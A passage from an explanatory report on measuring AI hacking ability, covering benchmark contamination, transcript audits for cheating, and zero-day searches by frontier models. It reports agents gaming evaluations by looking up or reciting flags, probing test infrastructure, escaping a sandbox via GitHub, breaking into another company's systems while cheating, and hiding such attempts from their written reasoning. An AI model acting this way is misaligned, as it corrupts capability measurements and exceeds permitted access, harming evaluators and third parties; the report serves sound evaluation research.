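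The result could also be due to luck, since chance alone would produce a difference of 14 puzzles or more about one time in ten if the two sets of runs are independent. The direction of the result is plausible, but 3.9 points is a poor estimate of how much recall contributed.

### Whether models can recite the flags

A more direct approach is to look for flags that a model produces without doing the work. This kind of analysis produced the leakage rate of about 14% on InterCode-CTF that the previous section used as a value for m. Shi and colleagues took the rate from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey and comparison of AI hacking agents. That paper gives the figure as 14.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributes it to the researchers who built EnIGMA.

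The EnIGMA researchers had noticed that the model sometimes issued a command and then, in the same response, invented the output instead of waiting for the real one. They called this soliloquising, and it affected 38.4% of the model's runs on InterCode-CTF. Sometimes the invented output contained the correct flag, which the model could hardly have known unless it had seen it in training. Peng and colleagues add that soliloquising is unreliable and often a sign that the model is stuck. In their tests, 8 of 13 open-source hacking systems submitted an invented flag on at least one puzzle. Invented flags are therefore common, and only a correct one is evidence of recall.

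The 14.1% figure could be too low even for the model it describes. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reveree* that the EnIGMA researchers looked for runs in which the agent submitted a flag in a single step or without any analysis. This check catches only the most blatant recall. An agent that remembers the method from a walkthrough and then carries out each step on the real files looks the same as one that worked out the method itself.

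Benkraouda and colleagues gave models the description of a puzzle, withheld the files needed to solve it and asked for the flag. The puzzles all involved reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. On puzzles from picoCTF, a comparatively easy collection, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 2 of 27 puzzles (7.4%). It gave a partial match, with at least four consecutive characters in common, for 25.9%. GPT-5 and a Codex model produced partial matches for 25.9% and 18.5% of the puzzles but no exact ones.

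An exact match is strong evidence of recall. A partial match is weaker evidence because flags often contain a joke about the puzzle's theme. For example, one NYU puzzle about aiming a jump in a program has a flag that spells "you're a master aimer" with some letters replaced by digits. A model could guess four characters of such a phrase from the puzzle's description.

On the NYU puzzles, the models produced no exact flags, and at most 3.3% of their answers were partial matches. This weakens the case that recall caused the gap between NYU CTF Bench and the live competitions. If newer models cannot reproduce these flags from memory, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably weren't reproducing many of them that way. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and Benkraouda and colleagues tested only reverse-engineering puzzles. The older models could also have memorized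 how to solve a puzzle without memorizing its flag. By contrast, the high leakage on InterCode-CTF fits this test's results well, since that benchmark takes all its puzzles from picoCTF.

Benkraouda and colleagues also tried to detect memory of methods. They renamed the puzzles each model had solved or reworded their descriptions, then ran the agent again. On picoCTF, success fell by at most 5 points. On the NYU puzzles, renaming lowered success by about 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 19 for the Codex model and 30 for GPT-5. Rewording the description lowered it by 8, 13 and 25 points, respectively.

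Unreliable performance could produce these drops even if the models did not rely on recognising the puzzles. Each model had only one attempt at each puzzle, and the second run included only puzzles it had solved in the first. A model that solves a hard puzzle 70% of the time will fail 30% of reruns even if the puzzle is unchanged. Unreliability would also explain why the drops were larger on the harder NYU puzzles, where the models could recite almost no flags. Rerunning the unchanged puzzles would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

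A small drop would not rule out memory either. Peng and colleagues note that hiding a target's name prevents a model from recognising it by name but does not remove what the model remembers about exploiting that sort of flaw.

### Bugs from before and after the knowledge cutoff

Wang and colleagues split the bugs in CyberGym by whether they became public before or after each model's knowledge cutoff. They did this for the four models with more than 50 later bugs. If the models had relied heavily on recall, they should have succeeded less often on the later bugs. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse, and its drop was not statistically significant.

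The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. They use the two-proportion Z-test, one of the two tests that Wang and colleagues applied, with the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Later successes at or below which the drop would be significant | True later rate at which the test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop |
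|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 4 | about 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 6 | about 3.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 3 | about 2.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | none | none |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of the 142 later bugs. If it had reproduced 6, the drop would have been statistically significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, the model's true success rate had to fall by two-thirds, from 9.7% to about 3.3%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the rate had to fall by more than 70%. For o4-mini, even zero successes after the cutoff would not have been significant, so the test could not have detected any drop.

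Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact. Their data rule out recall as the source of most of these models' successes, but recall could still have contributed substantially. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate on later bugs runs from a drop of about 6.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half in GPT-4.1's success rate, the study would have needed about 290 later bugs, twice as many as were available.

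GPT-4.1 is also the model that scored highest on old puzzles in the live-competition experiment, averaging 16.9%, compared with 7.1% on live ones. Both experiments suggest that it does worse on newer tasks, but neither shows why, and a drop in one of four models on CyberGym could easily be due to chance.

Models probably recall less on CyberGym than on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking puzzles. Players publish detailed walkthroughs of CTFs, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that the reasoning needed to reproduce a software bug is rarely public. The answer to a CyberGym task is a file that crashes a program, and it may be a long string of bytes that is hard to memorize. The result is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks whose solutions are easy to read and remember.

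The paper also compares the difficulty of the two groups of bugs. The known crash-causing files had similar lengths before and after the cutoff, and agents generally find bugs that require longer files harder to reproduce. This is a reasonable check, but two bugs with equally long files can still differ greatly in difficulty. Automated tools may find a program's easiest bugs first, in which case later bugs would be harder and agents could do worse on them even if they hadn't recalled any of the earlier ones.

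Testing a model on bugs made public after its training cutoff is less effective at excluding knowledge that helps it find them than at excluding the bugs themselves. A bug that became public in 2025 may be in code that the model read during training years earlier. Familiarity with that code is useful, but it isn't recall of the answer, and an attacker using the model would benefit from it in the same way.

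Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of skill when they ran GPT-4.1 without any description of the bug it was supposed to find. It reproduced 3.5% of all the bugs and the same share of the later ones (5 of 142). Five successes are too few for a precise comparison, but in those five cases the agent had no description and, in all likelihood, no published account in its training data.

### Smart contracts exploited after the cutoff

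Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. Their code is often public. Researchers can copy a blockchain into a simulator and attack a contract there without affecting real funds. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this approach to build SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. It succeeds if its balance in the simulator rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency.

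Ten models, with eight attempts each, collectively exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Memory could have helped considerably, because the contracts came from a public catalogue that includes working code for each attack. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, taken as June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. The models exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts that were attacked after its cutoff.

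Subtracting the later contracts from the total leaves 188 successes in 371 earlier ones, or 51%. The models did slightly better on the later contracts, whose attacks they could not have read about in training. But with only 34 later contracts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to about 23 points better. The collective score counts a contract as exploited if any one of the ten models succeeds, so it can also hide recall by a single model.

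The change over time is more informative. Within a year, AI agents' success rate on the later contracts rose from 2% to 56%. If the cutoff dates are right, none of the models had seen these attacks in training, so the increase must come mostly from better skill. Xiao and colleagues caution that some contamination may remain because the attacks are so public. The dollar total is a less reliable measure of skill because two contracts account for 92% of it.

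In a test designed to avoid published answers altogether, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two zero-days and wrote working exploits worth $3,694 in the simulator. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a user's reward paid it out. In the other, anyone could claim fees that belonged to someone else. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker independently discovered it and stole about $1,000.

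The agents cannot have produced these two exploits by recalling a published attack, although they may have recognised a familiar type of mistake. The agents succeeded on 0.07% of the contracts, but this isn't comparable with the benchmark's 56%, because every benchmark contract has a flaw that someone has exploited, while most of the 2,849 may have none that an attacker could profit from. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed, so the search shows that they have some skill but not how much. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per exploit.

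In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. Each model again had eight attempts per contract. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model.

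Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Even if the model succeeds on only 78% of fresh tasks, recalling published answers would save it time but add little to its score. The older finding that scores were more than twice as high on known puzzles as on live ones is therefore a misleading guide to this model's performance on smart contracts.

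Old tasks can sometimes provide evidence of skill too, if the model solves them in an unpublished way. Cheng and colleagues describe such a case from ExploitBench, a set of 41 fixed bugs in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The publicly known attacks on one bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's builders had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier attack, and both had dismissed it as too complex. The model could have remembered the bug, but it probably didn't remember a solution that nobody had published. One example doesn't show how many of the model's other successes were original.

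### Training without the hazardous text

All these experiments rely on the dates or publicity of the tasks to infer what a model remembers. Changing the training data is more direct, because a model cannot recall a text it has never seen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns. The filtering is meant to be a safeguard that still works if someone tampers with the model after the developer has published its weights. Unlearning, by contrast, tries to remove the material after the model has learned it.

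*Deep Ignorance* uses the biology questions from WMDP to measure the model's knowledge. A model can answer some of these questions correctly from the four options alone, for instance because the correct option is longer or more carefully worded, and this could hide the effect of filtering. The study therefore also uses a subset of 868 questions, which excludes every question that three other models answered correctly from the options alone.

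Suppose 30% of the questions in a test have such a shortcut, and a model has no relevant knowledge. It gets that 30% right, plus a quarter of the remaining 70% by guessing, and scores 47.5%. Someone who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that filtering had failed. Without the shortcut questions, the score would be close to 25%. Shortcuts can therefore also make a score overstate dangerous knowledge, even when the model has no memory of the test.

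Filtering training data can show that a model's knowledge depends on a certain body of text, but it cannot easily show whether the model had memorised the benchmark. If someone removes both a virology paper and a web page that reproduces a test question about it, a lower score could be due to either removal. Memory and skill are also hard to separate on a multiple-choice knowledge test, because remembering facts is much of what the test measures. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that WMDP's questions do not directly test whether a model could help with a biological attack, which may also require the model to interpret images or use tools.

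The results of such an experiment would be hard to interpret for hacking too. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, one of them with cyberattack material filtered out of its training data. The filtered version scores 80% on a hacking test, and the other scores 90%. That would suggest that much of the model's hacking ability comes from general skills such as programming and reasoning, which it can learn from harmless text. But if the filter missed some walkthroughs, part of the 80% could still come from recall.

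The unfiltered version may have remembered many answers even though the two scores differ by only 10 points, because a capable model can solve many of the same tasks without recall. Suppose the removal eliminated all recall and left the model's skill unchanged. Then p is 80%, S is 90%, and m = (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. On these assumptions, the unfiltered version would have remembered the answers to half the tasks.

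The assumption that skill stayed the same is doubtful, because cyberattack material also includes techniques that apply to new targets. If removing it reduced skill, recall explains less of the drop and m is lower. A cleaner experiment would remove only the solutions to the benchmark's own tasks and keep textbooks and general security research. A drop in the score would then be much stronger evidence of recall. Testing both versions of the model on new tasks would show whether the removal had also reduced its skill.

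## Audits of test transcripts: how often models find the answer instead of working it out

Comparing scores on old and new tasks gives an average effect but doesn't identify which successes came from a published answer. An auditor can often find out by reading the transcript, which records the model's messages, the commands it ran and the output it received. If the model downloads a walkthrough and submits the flag printed in it, the transcript shows the download. Recall is harder to detect, because the only sign that a model remembered a solution may be a correct answer that comes suspiciously early.

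### How an audit works

Testers produce too many transcripts for people to read in full, so a second language model searches them first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a system with three reviewer models. Each receives the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each suspected shortcut, the reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts the case if the ratings average at least 5.

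Suppose an agent is meant to solve a puzzle by working out the key to a coded message. Instead, it searches for the puzzle's name, finds the flag on a page and submits it. The reviewer models mark those steps, and a person then checks whether the agent had already worked out the key by itself.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewer models often mislabeled legitimate solutions as shortcuts, particularly on CTF puzzles, whose designers hide flags in many ways. The models were much more reliable when given the official write-ups of the intended solutions.

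Human checks remove false alarms, but people don't normally read the transcripts that the reviewer models don't flag, so the final count is a lower bound. If the models catch 80% of shortcuts and find 8 in 1,000 transcripts, the true number is 10. Testers can estimate the share missed by running the models on transcripts with known shortcuts, but this only works for kinds of shortcut that someone has already noticed.

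### Successful shortcuts in CAISI's tests

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of running this system on CAISI's old test logs. In four of the Cybench logs, or 0.3%, the agent solved the puzzle by finding its flag or a walkthrough online. The agent was GPT-5 in three of these cases and o3 in the other. These figures imply a total of roughly 1,300 Cybench logs.

The system found no successful lookups by the older or weaker models, so the average doesn't show how the models differed. GPT-5's rate depends on how many times it attempted each of the 40 puzzles. Three lookups would be 7.5% of its logs if it tried each puzzle once, but 1.5% if it tried each five times.

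The rate was higher on CAISI's internal 15-task version of CVE-Bench. Each task names a publicly catalogued vulnerability and asks the agent to use it against a server. The grader checks only the effect, such as whether the server has stopped responding. In 4.8% of the logs, the agent produced the effect without using the named vulnerability. These agents' scores overstated their ability to exploit the vulnerabilities in the test, even though they hadn't looked up an answer. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault.

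CAISI had not told agents not to look up flags online on Cybench, or to use only the named vulnerability on CVE-Bench, so agents that took these shortcuts weren't necessarily breaking a rule. Attempted shortcuts failed much more often than they succeeded. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

### Attempted shortcuts in the UK's tests

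*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It defines an attempt as any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and is meant to reach the goal by a shortcut. This includes searching for solutions online, attacking a computer that isn't the target and probing the test software for the answer.

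All five models made such attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), each model had 475 runs. That makes 261 attempts in 2,375 runs, or 11%.

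AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. As far as they know, no published result includes a success that relied on an undetected shortcut. AISI's scores may therefore not be inflated at all, despite the 11% figure. That figure can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successes.

Auditors cannot rely on asking the models. UK AISI found that models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cases.

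A faulty test can lead a model to look for shortcuts. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have worked against a less secure system.

### Tracing where each flag came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced successful runs back to where the flag first appeared. They gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. After they excluded 47 faulty runs, 1,388 remained, and the agents obtained the correct flag in 1,056.

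Two judge models labelled each step of a run, and the study checked whether a real attack on the target came before the flag appeared. By the main judge's labels, 72.9% of the flags followed such an attack. In another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its written reasoning without running anything that produced it, and people confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither an attack nor a confirmed derivation behind them.

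The test environment directly exposed 151 of those unsupported flags, so the agent could read them without an attack. Only 17 cases, or 1.6% of the flags, involved recalling or looking up published answers.

The figure of 151 may be too high. Reference solutions had made CAISI's reviewers much more reliable on CTF puzzles, but these judges had none. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a real solution can look like a shortcut when the puzzle is trivial. For example, an easy puzzle may only require finding a readable string in a file. Security researchers who rechecked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 86.7% of the labels marking an attack as missing.

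The count of 17 probably understates recall, because it excludes cases where an agent remembered a method and then carried it out on the target.

In one of the lookups, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the Cybench server it was supposed to attack, and copied the flag from a write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository. In a case of recall, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, called the puzzle well known and gave the flag from memory. In both runs, as with AISI's impossible task, the model could not solve the task as intended, so they are poor evidence of how often a model takes a shortcut when the test works properly.

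A simple automated check could not reliably identify the unsupported flags. It searched the command that produced each flag for suspicious words, and picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags but also 28.2% of those that followed a real attack. The same command can be ordinary analysis in one puzzle and a shortcut in another.

### Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview

Blocking most of the internet does not stop a model from looking up answers if they are on a site that remains open. In August 2026, the security company Frontier Security reported such a case with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, explains that the test environment blocked most websites but allowed a few that agents could install software from. One of these was GitHub, which also hosted the benchmark and its solutions. The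 model tested its connection, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answer.

Frontier Security's chief executive told Bloomberg that the public model's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model", according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The sandbox incident is weak support for that claim, because downloading public files takes no hacking skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not achieve full control of the target software on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But it did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

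Published solutions also turned up in Anthropic's own tests. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote that they asked the model to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. In a few cases, the model referred to published walkthroughs. It was probably remembering them, because the standard setup had no internet connection.

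The same article describes a test in which the model chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones and wrote working attacks for more than half. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains these results, since the model wrote equally sophisticated attacks on unreported flaws. Those attacks are good evidence that the model has the skill, but they don't show how many of the known flaws it would have exploited without having read about them. The footnote gives no count from which to estimate the effect of memory.

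### How far shortcuts could move a score

Counting runs that succeed by a shortcut as failures lowers the score by those runs' share of all runs. Some of the agents would have solved the task anyway, so the score overstates unaided skill by between zero and that share. At CAISI's average rate for each benchmark, a score of 50% would fall to 45.2% on CVE-Bench and 49.7% on Cybench.

| Evidence | Share of all runs | Largest effect on the average score |
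|---|---|---|
| CAISI, lookups on Cybench | 0.3% | 0.3 points |
| CAISI, named vulnerability not used on CVE-Bench | 4.8% | 4.8 points |
| Milner and colleagues, recalled or looked-up flags | 1.2% (17 of 1,388) | 1.2 points |
| Milner and colleagues, exposed flags | 10.9% (151 of 1,388) | 10.9 points |
| UK AISI, attempts by the model with the highest rate | 14.1% (67 of 475) | 14.1 points if every attempt had succeeded and nobody had noticed |

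These limits cover only the cases the audit detected. But if looking up answers had raised CAISI's average Cybench score by 5 points, the audit must have missed about 94% of the successful lookups. That seems unlikely, because copying a flag from a website leaves an obvious trace.

Milner and colleagues report larger reductions, of 17.4 to 22.6 points depending on the model, because they also removed flags that agents had derived in their reasoning. The agents' overall success rate was 76% with every flag counted, 55% with only observed attacks counted, and 64% with both observed attacks and confirmed derivations counted. The 64% figure is the fairer measure of skill, because deriving a flag by reasoning is a legitimate solution, just as it is when a person solves a cipher on paper.

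The effect on one model can be much larger than the average. Each task on a 15-task benchmark is worth 6.7 points, so a model that exploits loopholes in three tasks could gain 20 points. Models also looked up answers far more often when researchers encouraged it. The CTFusion agent that had to begin with a web search used published answers in about 13% of its runs.

Shortcuts affect some headline measures more than they affect a success rate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on software tasks, which is the task length at which its success rate falls below 50%. The estimate was 11.3 hours with shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Discarding the runs with shortcuts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Few tasks in the set were long enough to be informative at that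 level, and for several of them discarding the shortcuts left no data. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. A horizon that covers only cyber tasks, such as AISI's, could have the same weakness.

Transcripts can also show where a test understates a model's capabilities. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can make a model look less capable than it is. An audit that looks only for shortcuts will correct scores downwards and leave these errors in place.

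### When a shortcut is evidence of danger

A real attacker can search the web too. If a company hasn't fixed a disclosed vulnerability, an agent that finds a published attack and adapts it to the company's server has done real damage. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to such vulnerabilities, known as N-days. A test without internet access could understate this danger, and CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the limits of a model's abilities. Agents also use the web legitimately during tests, mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation.

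A copied flag doesn't give an attacker access to any other computer, but a published method may work on a real target, even if the model helps only slightly more than a search engine would. Testers could allow web search on new tasks, so that an agent can look up techniques but has no finished answer to copy.

Successes by unintended routes also need careful interpretation. On CVE-Bench, an agent that overwhelms a server has caused the specified disruption, and a criminal might not care how. But the agent hasn't shown that it can exploit the named flaw, which matters a great deal if that flaw would let an attacker steal data.

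Cheating on a benchmark can take more skill than solving it as intended. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI models trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark broke into another company's systems, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Marking that run as a failure would be correct for the benchmark, but it would leave out much stronger evidence of dangerous capability than the intended solution could have provided.

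## Open-ended searches for vulnerabilities that no benchmark lists

Even a careful audit of transcripts can miss that an agent remembered its method. Testers can avoid this problem by asking for an attack nobody has published. In an open-ended search, an agent receives a program or a network and looks for any way to attack it. It has no listed answer to recall or look up, and any attack it finds is one that benchmarks built from known examples did not test.

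Claude Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, and Carlini and colleagues found it hard to tell new abilities from remembered solutions. So in early 2026 they had the model look for zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) instead.

### How testers confirm a zero-day

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a model finds a previously unknown bug, the discovery must be genuine, because the model cannot remember a report that nobody has written. This is nearly right, but a bug that a program's maintainers don't know about may still be public. A user may have described the same crash on an obscure forum, or another project that copied the code may have fixed the flaw years ago. Such cases are probably rare.

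Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, so testers need a check that doesn't depend on the report. For memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, they use a sanitizer. This tool adds checks that crash the program when such an error occurs. Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

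A real bug can still be old, harmless or a duplicate. Wang and colleagues took the inputs their agents had written and ran them on the newest version of each program, traced the causes of the remaining crashes by hand and removed duplicates. They reported 34 zero-days to the maintainers, who had fixed 10 of them by the time the paper appeared.

Anthropic first asks a second copy of Mythos Preview whether each bug report is real and important. Human contractors then check the most serious ones before the maintainers see them. Of 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues say that if this level of agreement holds for the remaining reports, Mythos Preview has found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. But the 198 reports were probably not a random sample,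 since the contractors get the most serious bugs first, and the model's ratings may be less accurate for the others.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April 2026, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic could not safely publish the rest. The company published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. When it releases one of these reports, anyone can recompute its fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the report is correct.

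### Finds in CyberGym and the rise in its scores

Agents that were supposed to reproduce old bugs found the nine zero-days described earlier by accident. These flaws had been present for at least 969 days on average. The agents' unintended crashes, in 60 projects, also revealed 18 cases where the maintainers' fix had not fully removed the original bug.

Wang and colleagues then searched deliberately for unknown vulnerabilities, giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 open-source projects, containing 1,748 programs, with no description of any bug. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which yielded 7 zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which yielded 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so together they found 25.

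GPT-5 was also much better at reproducing known bugs. With high reasoning effort it reproduced 22.0% of a 300-bug sample, the best result in the study, whereas GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. But a comparison of two models is little evidence for that, and it supports only the claim that the benchmark ranked them correctly. Nobody could have predicted from the 22% score how many zero-days GPT-5 would find.

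The study also shows how much an attacker could gain by trying more than one agent. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four different sets of agent software, and each solved a similar share of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best agent solved alone. Although all four used the same model, they succeeded on partly different tasks, so their attempts were at least partly independent. The earlier calculation of an attacker's chances showed that a score understates the danger most when attempts are independent.

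CyberGym's top score rose from about 20% in 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an analysis posted on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, gives that figure for the model of the same name and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Some of the rise may come from better agent software and larger budgets, since Wang and colleagues limited most agents to 100 steps per task. Newer models may also have recalled bugs from their training data. All of CyberGym's bugs were public by late April 2025, so a model whose training data run past that date has no fresh tasks left for the before-and-after comparison that Wang and colleagues made for older models.

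### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet access, and asked the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. To stop copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers gave each copy a different file to concentrate on, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

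The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

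In several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000 in total, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on. Years of automated testing and human review had missed the flaw, though Carlini and colleagues did not think an attacker could easily do much with it. In the operating system FreeBSD, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of certain servers. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request.

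Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 far more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Tom's Hardware reports Mythos Preview's results as 72.4% and 11.6%, which implies about 250 attempts. The test program left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after taking over one part of the browser, so the 181 exploits would have needed further steps to work on an ordinary user's computer.

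CyberGym showed little of this difference. Mythos Preview scored only a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on the benchmark, but its success rate in the Firefox test was at least 70 times as high. To succeed on CyberGym, a model only has to produce an input that crashes a program, and Opus 4.6 was already good at that. Anyone who used CyberGym to judge how much more dangerous the new model was would have underestimated the change, even if both scores came entirely from skill.

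Anthropic got similar results in a broader internal test, which ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all on fully updated software.

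The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Nearly a dozen of these combined two, three or four vulnerabilities. A list of the individual flaws would therefore have overstated the danger from a remote attacker and understated what someone with an account could do by combining them.

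### How much an intended answer leaves out

These finds show that unlisted routes exist, but they don't show how many successes a benchmark misses. ExploitGym, a set of 898 fixed vulnerabilities from the CyberGym team and several partners, provides some evidence on that question. An agent receives a vulnerable program and information about one flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to run its own code on a remote copy of the program and retrieve a flag. A second model judges whether the agent used the intended flaw or another one.

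Cheng and colleagues report the results with a two-hour limit and some security defences switched off.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Through another flaw | Other flaws as a share of all captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 58% |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks if only the intended flaw counts and on 25% if any flaw counts. For Opus 4.6, the share rises from 1.7% to 4.0%. Counting only the intended flaw would therefore have underestimated both agents' ability to take over the program.

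Counting only captures that used the intended flaw also exaggerates the difference between the models. Mythos Preview was more than ten times as successful as Opus 4.6 by that count, but about six times as successful by total captures. This is probably because a weaker model can succeed only where the program has an easier flaw than the intended one. As models improve, they may need easier flaws less often, and the share of successes that a list of intended flaws misses could fall.

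These 90 extra captures can't be counted as 90 zero-days, because ExploitGym uses old versions of software, which may contain several flaws that have since become public, and some tasks may share the same alternative flaw. The judge model may also have misclassified some attempts. But the agents were given a description of one flaw and told to use it, so the test probably understates how often they would succeed through other flaws if they were free to choose.

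ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier, shows how quickly models can reach the top score on even a difficult benchmark. The agent receives each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and the test checks 16 steps on the way to a full exploit. In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the flaws. No other model did this with the standard agent software, although one did so twice with its own. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026).

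### A network with no planted way in

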